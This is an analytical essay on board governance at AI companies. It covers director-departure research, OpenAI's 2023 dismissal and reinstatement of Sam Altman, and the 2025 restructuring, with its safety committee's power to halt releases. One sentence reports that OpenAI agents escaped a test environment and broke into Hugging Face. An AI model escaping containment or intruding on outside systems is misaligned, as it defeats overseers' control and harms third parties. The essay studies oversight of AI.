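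The fall was larger when the dead director had held the "swing vote", the researchers' term for the seat that gave independent directors their majority. Overcoming Bias' *Rah Firm Board Outsiders*, a blog post about the study, describes the typical board as having nine members, five of them outsiders. If one outsider dies, the board splits four to four between outsiders and insiders. The larger fall suggests that investors cared about this shift, and it is the closest the research comes to measuring how an empty seat changes the balance of power.

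Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015) report in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* that the median price reaction in Nguyen and Nielsen's data was indistinguishable from zero, so a minority of important directors produced the average fall. Similarly, Fogel, Ma and Morck (2014) found in *Powerful Independent Directors* that share values fell significantly only when the director who died had been well connected. Overcoming Bias quotes a much larger figure of about 5 per cent, which comes from 30 directors who were independent on some boards and insiders on others. Comparing the same person in both roles separates independence from talent, but even without that comparison the price fall in these cases was 3.5 per cent, so they were unusual to begin with.

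Resignations are more common than sudden deaths, and Fahlenbrach and his co-authors studied them on a larger scale. They followed independent directors at 2,282 American companies from 1999 to 2010 and recorded 7,154 departures. About 7.5 per cent of the directors left each year, most often because they had reached retirement age.

That rate gives a rough idea of how soon ordinary turnover could paralyse a board. Suppose each member of a nine-seat board with a quorum of five has a 7.5 per cent chance of leaving in any year, regardless of what the others do, and nobody fills the empty seats. The chance that five or more leave within one year, leaving the board without a quorum, is about 1 in 4,300. Over three years it rises to about 1 in 43. Ordinary turnover is therefore a minor threat as long as the board fills its empty seats every year.

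Departures with a common cause are much more dangerous, and this research can't measure them. Fahlenbrach and colleagues dropped every company-year in which more than five directors left, because a change in control had probably caused the departures. Those years would matter most for an oversight board. Even in the remaining data, departures were linked to events at the company. Directors were about 26 per cent more likely to leave in a given year if the chief executive had left during the previous year, and they were also more likely to leave when the company performed badly.

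The study mainly examined whether directors' departures predict trouble for their companies. The researchers estimated each director's chance of staying another year from factors such as age, other jobs and attendance. If the chance was above 75 per cent and the director left anyway, they counted the departure as a surprise. About 30 per cent of departures were surprises. Over the following year, companies that had lost a director by surprise earned shareholders 0.29 to 0.51 percentage points less per month than companies that had lost nobody. They were also more likely to correct their published accounts, face a lawsuit for securities fraud or make an acquisition that investors disliked. Companies with only expected departures had no such problems.

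Either the loss of a good director damaged these companies, or the directors saw trouble coming and left. To test which was true, Fahlenbrach and his co-authors studied 124 independent directors who had died in office, since a death is not a response to expected trouble such as a lawsuit. After these deaths, companies did no worse than usual. The researchers conclude that directors mostly leave because they expect bad news. This is sensible, but 124 deaths over a dozen years may be too few to detect moderate harm, and most of the companies could presumably find a replacement.

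Oversight bodies should expect members to quit ahead of bad news, as some company directors do. Members have reputations to protect, and someone who expects a company to release a dangerous model may prefer to be gone when it happens. The board then loses its most worried member shortly before a decision that member's vote could have affected. Fahlenbrach and his co-authors suggest structuring directors' pay so that they lose money if they quit ahead of bad news.

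Outsiders could also treat an unexpected resignation as a warning, if they learn of it promptly. Asking members to state their reasons may not add much to what the fact and timing of the departure reveal. American companies have had to announce departures systematically since 2004, but Fahlenbrach and his co-authors cite work by Bar-Hava and colleagues showing that directors generally do not give the true reason.

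### Replacement by the chief executive's choices

When a director leaves, the chief executive often influences who comes next. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) measure this influence as the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, which they call co-option. In their sample of American companies from 1996 to 2010, the average was 0.47.

Chief executives were less likely to be dismissed for poor results when their boards had more co-option. An increase in co-option of one standard deviation, a typical difference between boards, weakened the link between poor results and dismissal by about two thirds. Chief executives with more co-opted boards were also paid more, but their pay did not depend more on results, and their companies spent more on buildings and equipment. Another study, *Not clawing the hand that feeds you*, found that co-opted boards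 were less likely to adopt clawbacks, rules that let a company recover executives' pay.

The share of directors who met the usual definition of independence explained little about dismissals, pay or investment. Independent directors who joined after the chief executive behaved much like other co-opted directors, while a larger share of independent directors who had joined before the chief executive was associated with stricter monitoring. On average, this second group made up only 35 per cent of the board. Nguyen and Nielsen's data on directors who died suddenly are consistent with this. According to HKUST's summary, the share-price reaction was 1.8 percentage points more favourable if the current chief executive had appointed the director who died.

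Co-option rises the longer a chief executive stays, so it might just reflect a long and successful tenure. Coles and colleagues removed the part of co-option that tenure predicts and got similar results. They also used new stock exchange rules from 2002 that required most directors to be independent. Companies that fell short had to appoint new directors while the existing chief executive was in office, so rules meant to strengthen boards increased co-option. This test also gave broadly the same results. The data on dismissals are approximate. Companies rarely admit to firing anyone, so Coles and colleagues counted any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as forced out.

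This is probably the most useful finding for an oversight body, because it concerns behaviour and does not depend on share prices. It suggests that a company able to influence appointments can weaken its overseers without removing anyone or changing a rule. At a departure rate of 7.5 per cent a year, about half of a board's seats change hands in nine years. Vacancies speed this up. If the chief executive's choices hold four of nine seats and two of the other five members leave without being replaced, the four become a majority of seven. A board could let outsiders follow the change by publishing its co-option figure every year, which is the share of sitting members who joined under the current chief executive.

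Co-option may also benefit companies. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* finds that it promotes innovation, because managers who feel secure in their jobs take more risks with new technology. Shareholders may welcome this, but an oversight body exists partly to restrain such risks, so the finding is another reason not to let the company appoint the body's members.

### Staggered boards and supermajority rules

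A hostile bidder needs two annual elections to win a majority on a nine-seat board with staggered terms in three classes. Researchers have disagreed for two decades about whether that delay is good for shareholders.

*The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (Bebchuk and Cohen, 2005) found that companies with staggered boards had a lower Tobin's Q, particularly when the charter established the arrangement, so shareholders could not remove it by amending the bylaws. Faleye (2007, cited in Coles et al.) found that chief executives' pay depended less on performance at such companies. Both results fit the view that directors who are safe from shareholders are less strict with managers. But a company with a low share price is also an attractive takeover target and may adopt a staggered board for protection.

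In *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited*, Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017) followed companies as they adopted or dropped staggered boards. They found no sign that adopting one lowered a company's value, and found gains at companies where innovation or long relationships with customers and employees mattered most. They argue that a staggered board lets a company commit to projects that take years to pay off. In *Settling the Staggered Board Debate*, Amihud, Schmid and Solomon (2018) found no significant effect on value in either direction.

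Two Delaware court rulings in 2010 created a natural experiment on staggered boards, but the results were inconclusive. The first ruling allowed shareholders of Airgas, a gas supplier, to bring forward an annual meeting, which weakened staggered boards generally. A higher court reversed it weeks later. Cohen and Wang (2013) found that share prices moved as if investors thought staggered boards reduced a company's value. Amihud and Stoyanov (2017) found that this result was no longer statistically significant once they removed some very small companies.

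Anthropic plans a staggered board, and other AI companies may consider one for their overseers. The research gives them no strong reason to expect harm, but it examines whether shareholders gain from being able to replace directors quickly. With an oversight body, the concern is instead that whoever appoints its members will replace them too quickly. Staggering slows replacement only at the end of terms, because fewer terms end at once, and it doesn't prevent five of nine members from resigning in the same week.

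Studies of company boards cover supermajority rules mainly through the entrenchment index, which Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009) introduced in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* A company scores one point for each of six provisions that protect its managers: a staggered board, a supermajority requirement for mergers, a supermajority requirement for changes to the charter, limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws, "poison pills" that make a hostile takeover very expensive, and "golden parachutes" that pay executives who lose their jobs in one. Companies with higher scores had lower values. However, the supermajorities in the index are of shareholders, and the score combines them with provisions unrelated to voting thresholds, so the index doesn't measure what happens when a board requires two thirds of its own members to agree.

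## OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023 and agreed five days later to reinstate him. OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose directors also controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft owned 49 per cent of the subsidiary but had no authority over the directors (Confino, 2023). Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a contract with investors, the mission of developing safe AI for everyone's benefit took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. On paper, the directors had wide discretion, and there were fewer of them than in January.

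### Three departures and no replacements

Loeber pieced together the board's membership from tax filings and archived web pages in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, a blog post from the day after the firing. The board had nine directors at the start of 2023. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other six were Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, a former adviser to OpenAI; Will Hurd, a former congressman; Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

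Hoffman left in January, citing possible conflicts with his investments. Zilis resigned on 23 March without giving a public reason, and Hurd resigned on 13 July to run for president. In a comment under Loeber's post, which links to press reports, a reader says that Altman forced Hoffman out. The reader also points out that Hurd had little choice, because American charities may not take part in election campaigns.

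| 2023 | Change | Sitting directors | Outsiders | Employees | Majority of sitting directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year | | 9 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| January | Hoffman leaves | 8 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 23 March | Zilis leaves | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 13 July | Hurd leaves | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 17 November | Altman and Brockman leave | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

D'Angelo joined the board two months after Elon Musk left in February 2018, but by mid-November 2023 the board had not replaced any of the three directors who left that year. Hoffman's seat had been empty for ten months, Zilis's for almost eight and Hurd's for four. The comment under Loeber's post attributes this to a stalemate over candidates, which The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal had reported. A stalemate is easy to believe because electing a director took a majority, and after July the board had three employees and three outsiders,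 so neither group could elect anyone without a vote from the other. Between March and July, the four remaining outsiders could have filled both empty seats by themselves if they had agreed on candidates.

People outside OpenAI would have had trouble noticing any of this, because the company announced few changes to its board and its own pages sometimes conflicted. On 11 March 2019, an OpenAI blog post listed Zilis as a director, while the new home page published the same day listed someone else and left her out.

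### What the bylaws required

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's registry of charities, includes the bylaws that took effect in January 2016. The bylaws allowed one to seven directors and let the nonprofit's members, who were the directors themselves, set the exact number. Only the members could elect or remove directors or amend the bylaws, and they could remove a director at any time, with or without cause.

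OpenAI's bylaws set the quorum at a majority of the directors "then in office", and a majority of those present could make decisions. Delaware's default rule counts vacant seats too, but OpenAI counted only sitting directors, so its quorum fell as directors left. The bylaws also allowed a sole remaining director to call meetings. George Farley's decisions as the last director of Applied Energetics were invalid because that company had three seats and one director was not a quorum. Under OpenAI's bylaws, he would probably have been a lawful quorum on his own.

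OpenAI had presumably amended the limit of seven by 2019, when the board reached eight, and it may have changed other clauses too. The simple-majority rule seems to have stayed in place. *Non-profit motives*, a magazine article from the time of the crisis, reports that a majority of directors could add or remove board members. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports the findings of David Schizer, a law professor who testified as an expert for Musk in 2026. He found that firing the chief executive also took a simple majority until October 2025, when OpenAI raised the requirement to two thirds of the subsidiary's nonemployee directors.

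Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner supplied four votes against Altman, the minimum for a majority on a board of six. On the nine-member board of January 2023, a majority was five, so they would have been one vote short, and they could not have formed a quorum by themselves.

Loeber thinks that the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. A seventh director could have talked the others out of the plan or told Altman about it, but could not have blocked it with a single vote, since four is still a majority of seven. Blocking it would have required two of the three to stay and vote no. The number of votes needed fell from five to four when Zilis left in March and did not change when Hurd left in July.

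Under the 2016 bylaws, a majority could also act without warning. A board meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director, and a board decision without a meeting required every director's signature, including Altman's. But a majority of all the same people, acting as members, could remove a director without notice by signing a written consent. Four of the six could therefore remove Altman and Brockman from the board first. They would then be the entire board and could dismiss the chief executive by unanimous written consent. If those clauses still applied in 2023, this route is consistent with what happened. The four signed Altman's dismissal on 16 November and told him by video call the next day, with Brockman absent. On a nine-member board, they would have needed a fifth signature to do the same.

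### A minority of the old board, or the last of its independence

The vacancies may have let a minority of the earlier board make a decision that the full board would have rejected. The best evidence comes from Sutskever, who gave a deposition on 1 October 2025 in Musk's 2024 lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the nonprofit mission. He agreed that he had been waiting for the right conditions on the board, which he described as a majority "not obviously friendly with Sam", and said they arose after a rapid series of departures. He had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. At the trial in May 2026 he again spoke of about a year of concern, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

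Loeber also objected to the makeup of the remaining board. McCauley and Toner both sat on the advisory board of the Center for the Governance of AI, a research group, and Loeber expected them to vote alike. Their two votes made up a third of a six-member board, compared with less than a quarter of a nine-member one. D'Angelo was building a chat service that partly competed with OpenAI.

The vacancies also allow a more favourable view of the four directors who removed Altman. All three departing members were outsiders, so the employees' share of the board rose from a third to a half. If one more outsider had left, employees would have held three of the five seats, and Altman's subordinates would have helped decide whether to keep him.

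Toner's seat was in some danger that autumn. In October she published a paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised its rival Anthropic. Altman reportedly clashed with her over it. Sutskever testified that he thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he discussed her removal with Altman and supported it at least at one point. Removing her would have taken four votes. If Brockman had sided with Altman, they would still have needed both Sutskever and McCauley. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a news report on the trial, Altman misled another director about whether McCauley intended to remove Toner.

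In testimony in 2026, former directors described a board that was already losing control. Toner spoke of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). She had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, and Robertson and Lopatto (2026) noted that this did not surprise her because she was used to the board knowing little. *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (Daily Journal, 2026) also reported her testimony that directors were routinely uninformed about major developments. McCauley said that the directors doubted what Altman told them, and that there were growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was exercising meaningful oversight of the subsidiary, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

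Both readings can be true, because the same departures made it easier to dismiss Altman and to remove Toner. Sutskever's vote could help either side, and within weeks he went from considering Toner's removal to voting for Altman's. The first reading, that the departures made it easier to dismiss Altman, has somewhat better support. Sutskever gained nothing by admitting that he had waited for Altman's allies to leave, whereas Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had led to the loss of their seats. But Sutskever's admission that he had considered removing Toner also supports their account. Nobody knows how the three absent directors would have voted. If one had shared the concerns of the four who voted against Altman, he would have lost on the full board by five votes to four.

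### Five days in November

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) use press reports to reconstruct how Altman's dismissal was reversed. Microsoft heard of the dismissal minutes before it happened. It publicly affirmed its partnership with OpenAI while privately pressing for Altman's return. Thrive Capital and other investors also campaigned for his return, and Brockman resigned in protest.

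Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever remembered Toner saying this, and testified that he had disagreed. Toner has said that a company lawyer tried to intimidate her, as Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*.

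On 19 November the directors replaced their interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. They told staff they stood by their decision to remove Altman. Microsoft then announced it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. The next day 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. On 22 November the board gave in. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him.

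The board had four members by the time Sutskever changed his mind, and the other three, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, were still enough for both a quorum and a decision. Nobody outside the board could remove them, so they could have kept Altman out indefinitely, though perhaps little of the company would have remained.

### Staff and capital can leave

If employees and investors can undo a decision within a week, rules about seats and quorums may hardly matter. The fullest legal argument for this view is *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had used "amoral drift" for the way listed companies shed social commitments, partly because a board that gives up profit risks a takeover by someone who won't. OpenAI protected its board from shareholders, but it paid its staff partly in equity and relied on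 Microsoft for money and computing power. The chapter calls groups like the staff and Microsoft "superstakeholders". They stand to gain from the company's growth, as shareholders do, and they can cripple the company by withdrawing their labor or computing power.

OpenAI's employees had a good deal to lose in November 2023, because outside investors were due to buy some of their shares. After the board dismissed Altman, those investors began pulling out and considered valuing the equity at zero. Thrive bought employees' shares the following February at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Employees risked little by leaving, because AI developers were in demand and Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

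The chapter openly speculates that the directors, who were remote from daily work at the company, misjudged how staff would react. Sutskever has since confirmed that he did, testifying that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". Money may not explain the whole reaction. Sutskever also owned equity and signed the letter, but said that he had not worried about losing his equity. Some employees may have trusted Altman, or resented his dismissal, for which the board gave them only a vague reason.

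Fried and Reiter cite other scholars who call the influence of public-interest directors at such companies "largely symbolic", but they worry as much about directors who do too much. In their view, OpenAI's board nearly wiped out the investors and also damaged its own cause, because Altman stayed while Murati, Sutskever and other researchers with a reputation for caution eventually left. They doubt that directors answerable to investors would have taken the risk. That is probably right, but such directors would also have been less likely to put safety ahead of the company's value.

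Formal rules did have some effect, and the objection goes too far if it denies this. In Fried and Reiter's other main case, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, independent directors could overrule the owner on matters of social mission. In 2025 a new parent company amended the bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified the chair and two other independent directors. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign the parent's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

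OpenAI's investors couldn't defeat the board by amending the bylaws, because only the directors could do that. They had to threaten the existence of the company they had funded, and the threat was credible only because nine tenths of the staff joined it. An oversight body can't count on its opponents failing to organise on that scale, but it can at least deny them the easier method of amending its bylaws.

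The rules also gave the directors bargaining power in the settlement, because they had to agree to their own replacement. D'Angelo kept a seat, and Altman did not regain his until March 2024, when three more new directors joined the board (Fortune, 2024).

### If the seats had been full

On a board of nine, the four directors who removed Altman would have needed to convince a fifth, and they might have learned sooner how the staff would respond. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Most of the screenshots in his 52-page memo on Altman came from Murati. The memo suggested several people the directors might talk to, but he knew of no discussion among them about doing so. The board also had no successor ready whom the staff would accept. Within three days, Murati, the first interim chief executive, had turned against the decision and Shear had replaced her.

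Electing directors took a majority, as did dismissing Altman, so once Sutskever had joined the three outside directors, the four could have filled the empty seats before dismissing Altman. A nine-member board with a permanent successor would have been harder to portray as a small group staging a coup. McCauley received reports that Altman and Brockman were describing it that way to employees.

Secrecy made recruiting new directors difficult. Sutskever sent his memo only to the three outsiders, in a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Any candidate the four approached could have leaked the plan, and some would surely have refused to join a board on the brink of such a fight, as Farley's candidates did. It would have been easier to fill the seats in the spring, before anyone needed the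 new directors' votes.

Even a full board might have had to back down when 700 employees threatened to quit. Firing Sam Altman was the decision most likely to provoke a walkout, because it put the value of employees' shares at risk and gave them a leader to follow if they left. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen propose a mandatory board committee on security and safety at AI startups. If such a committee blocked a single release, employees would have less reason to leave than they had in November 2023, although a long delay to a major product would also threaten the value of their shares.

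## OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that left one committee with the power to stop a model release. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose a revised plan after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions.

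The Foundation's special Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the Group's directors, and it can remove them at any time. It owns only 26 per cent of the Group's equity. Microsoft has about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

Shareholders can also remove directors, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the change. A two-thirds shareholder vote can dismiss up to a third of the Group's directors in any twelve months, but only the Foundation can fill the empty seats. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation objects, holders of about nine tenths of the other shares would have to agree to a dismissal.

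Removing directors by amending the bylaws would be harder for OpenAI's investors than it was for Ben & Jerry's parent company. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, its governance guidelines or any bylaw in a way that disproportionately harms the Foundation's Class N rights. The Foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors. The Foundation's own board is the weak point because it alone decides whether to keep the Class N shares.

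### Approving a release or halting one

The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the Foundation's board. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and it can order precautions, including halting a release that falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security matters, the committee and the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

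It is unclear whether a release can go ahead if the committee does nothing. California's memorandum gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security, which suggests that a release needs its consent. But the memorandum also gives the committee power to halt releases, which suggests that a release goes ahead unless the committee objects. The answer is probably in a contract between the Foundation and the Group, or in the board's written consent of September 2024, which set out the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that OpenAI had published neither.

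Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the committee, testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had delayed others by asking for more data before a "final review". He said there had been no pushback. A routine final review fits an approval power, though the formal requests for delay sound more like a veto.

Power over releases also does little about accidents before release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The committee oversees development as well as release, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes. OpenAI has since given the committee oversight of the investigation.

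### Seats, quorum and vacancies

California's memorandum and Delaware's published summary of its conditions do not specify a number of seats, a quorum or a deadline for filling vacancies on the Foundation's board or the committee. The Foundation's current bylaws do not appear to be public, so the best available guide is the nonprofit's 2016 bylaws, although OpenAI must have changed at least the limit on seats since then.

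| | Foundation board | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized seats | Current number not public | Not public |
| Sitting members after September 2026 | 11 | Probably 5 |
| Who appoints | The directors (2016 bylaws) | Not public; by default, the Foundation board |
| Who removes | The directors, with or without cause (2016 bylaws) | Not public; by default, the Foundation board |
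| Quorum | Majority of directors in office (2016 bylaws) | Not public; by default, majority of members then serving |
| Voting rule | Majority of those present (2016 bylaws) | Not public; by default, majority of those present |
| Vacancy | The directors may fill it, with no deadline (2016 bylaws) | Not public |

The last column lists Delaware's defaults, which the Foundation's bylaws or the 2024 consent could replace. The board's rules in the middle column make it self-perpetuating. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws also provided for annual elections with a holdover rule.

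Dismissing the chief executive now requires a two-thirds vote, reportedly of only the Group's nonemployee directors. The Group had six such directors in June 2026, so four votes could dismiss Altman and three allies could protect him. Shopifreaks reported Schizer's count that two allies were enough, but that works only if the two thirds includes Altman's own vote. The Group now has eight nonemployee directors, so dismissal requires six votes and three allies can still block it. If the Foundation still decides by simple majority, it could get around this threshold by first replacing Altman's supporters on the Group's board.

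### From three directors to eleven

Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on the board in November 2023. Taylor became chair.

| Date | Change | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | D'Angelo stays; Taylor and Summers join | 3 |
| March 2024 | Altman returns; Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo join | 7 |
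| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone joins | 8 |
| August 2024 | Kolter joins | 9 |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi joins | 10 |
| 2025 | Simo leaves to become an OpenAI executive | 9 |
| November 2025 | Summers leaves | 8 |
| July 2026 | David Vélez and Robin Vince join | 10 |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | 11 |

The last two totals assume that none of the eight directors listed in June 2026 has left since.

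A congressional committee released Summers's correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and he resigned three weeks after the restructuring. The next directors joined eight months later. His departure barely changed the voting, because a majority is five votes whether the board has nine members or eight.

Vélez runs the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Vince runs the American bank BNY. Both joined the boards of the Foundation and the Group. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Not For Private Gain objected that both banks are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

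Their arrival also changed the committee's voting strength on the wider board. When Kolter joined in August 2024, OpenAI listed the committee's other directors as Taylor, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman and Altman. Altman and Taylor left it the next month. If the other four stayed, they made up half of the eight Foundation directors in June 2026, so the other half could not outvote them. On that count, Vélez and Vince gave the directors outside the committee a majority of six to four, and Christiano, who also joined the committee, narrowed it to six to five.

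Departures shifted the balance of OpenAI's board in 2023, and two additions shifted it again in July 2026 without anyone leaving. Six of the eleven directors, a majority, are outside the safety committee. Unless OpenAI has changed the relevant clauses of its 2016 bylaws, those six could remove the other five from the board by written consent. The committee's power over releases would not prevent this, though nothing suggests that the six intend to do it.

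### Two directors outside the company

The conditions set by the attorneys general bar the committee's chair from the Group's board. Kolter, the chair, attends the board's meetings as a nonvoting observer and receives the same information as its directors. The conditions also required a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board by 28 October 2026.

OpenAI filled this place seven weeks before the deadline, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would join its board and the committee. He would be only an observer on the Group's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and was once a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. In *Personal statement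 on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

The appointment satisfies Delaware's condition, which requires at least two Foundation directors, including the chair, who do not serve on the Group's board. California's wording is less clear because it refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. If "current" means someone already on the board in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and an existing director should have left the Group's board. OpenAI had promised on its website that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation.

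The looser reading is more sensible, because a newcomer who has never directed the Group is arguably more independent of it than someone who has just left its board. Even Not For Private Gain, which checked each condition before Christiano's appointment, asked only for a nonprofit director besides the chair. Neither attorney general appears to have said publicly whether the condition is met.

Kolter and Christiano are the Foundation's only two separate directors, the minimum under this requirement. If either left, the Foundation would fall short, and the published conditions set no deadline for finding a replacement. Christiano is also the only sitting director eligible to replace Kolter as chair, unless someone gave up a seat on the Group's board.

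### If the committee loses members

Suppose the committee's five members are Kolter, Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Under Delaware's default, three must attend, and two of those three can order a halt. The quorum falls as members leave. With two members left, both must agree, and a sole remaining member could halt or approve a release alone. The committee would become unable to halt a release only if all five left.

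If OpenAI's unpublished rules instead count the quorum from five fixed seats, three departures would leave the committee unable to act. The two remaining members could not halt a release even if both thought it dangerous.

The unpublished contract determines who would decide next. If a release needs the committee's approval, it should wait until the Foundation's board appoints new members. If the committee has only a veto, the decision falls to the Group's managers and, above them, the Group's board, whose directors must still consider only the mission. The Foundation's full board could probably order a halt itself, because a committee normally exercises powers its board has delegated.

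That safeguard is weaker if the committee's members also leave the Foundation's board. After three such departures, Group directors would hold at least six of the Foundation's eight filled seats. After five, all six remaining Foundation directors would be Group directors, including Altman. Under the 2016 bylaws, four of the six would make a quorum and three could choose the new committee. They would still need a chair from outside the Group's board, so they would have to recruit someone or persuade one of themselves to leave the Group's board.

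The attorneys general might learn late of resignations from the committee. The Foundation must give California's attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but a resignation changes only its membership. Delaware's condition covers "significant changes in corporate governance", which could include a planned reshuffle but is less useful when several people resign at once. Once they knew, either attorney general could intervene under charity law, and California could also enforce its memorandum in a San Francisco court. Many nonprofits have nobody outside the board with standing to challenge it, a problem these powers partly address.

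Christiano's arrival as a fifth member removed one cause of deadlock, since the committee can no longer split evenly unless a member is absent or abstains.

### One group of directors or two

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board. OpenAI says this overlap is meant to keep the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success aligned, and "to avoid fragmented governance". This reasoning has some merit. Toner learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and a director who sits on the company's board is less likely to learn of a launch that way. Two separate boards might also give managers conflicting instructions.

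However, Kolter's role shows that a Foundation director can get the information without a vote on the Group's board. Conflicting instructions should not last long, since the Foundation can replace the Group's directors.

Critics fear that the people supervising the company will identify with it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That goes too far, given the 2023 dismissal and the two delays Kolter later described. Not For Private Gain argues more carefully that the power to appoint and remove Group directors protects the mission only if the people who hold it put the mission first, and that nine of them would be judging themselves as Group directors. If they favour the company, the Foundation's powers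 mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

The conditions rely partly on the directors to manage this conflict. Directors on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties from the Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. A majority of the Group's directors must be independent, but the Group's board decides whether a director's outside interests could compromise that independence. OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked what further safeguards would preserve the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

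Research on co-option gives the critics some support. Nine of the eleven Foundation directors (82 per cent), all except D'Angelo and Altman himself, joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019. The average in the study by Coles and colleagues was 47 per cent. The figure exaggerates Altman's influence, because the directors who had dismissed him negotiated the first replacements and because Christiano is not a typical company choice. It would still place OpenAI's board among those that the study found least likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor results.

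The overlap may also affect how well the committee works. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of dedicated staff, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Group "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation could get staff for the committee without the Group's agreement. California's memorandum obliges the Group to provide reasonable staff and services free of charge, and if the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. But Group directors have nine of the eleven votes on that board.

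Separating the boards would still leave some financial motive. The Foundation's wealth consists largely of Group shares, and it will receive more of them if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee towards speed. The interest is less direct than a director's duty to the company, and committee members must set it aside when reviewing a release.

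The critics have the better argument about the risk of capture, because the company defends the overlap between the boards mostly as a way to share information. If four more Foundation directors gave up their votes on the Group's board and became observers, like Kolter and Christiano, six of the Foundation's eleven directors would be independent of that board and could still attend its meetings.

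## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

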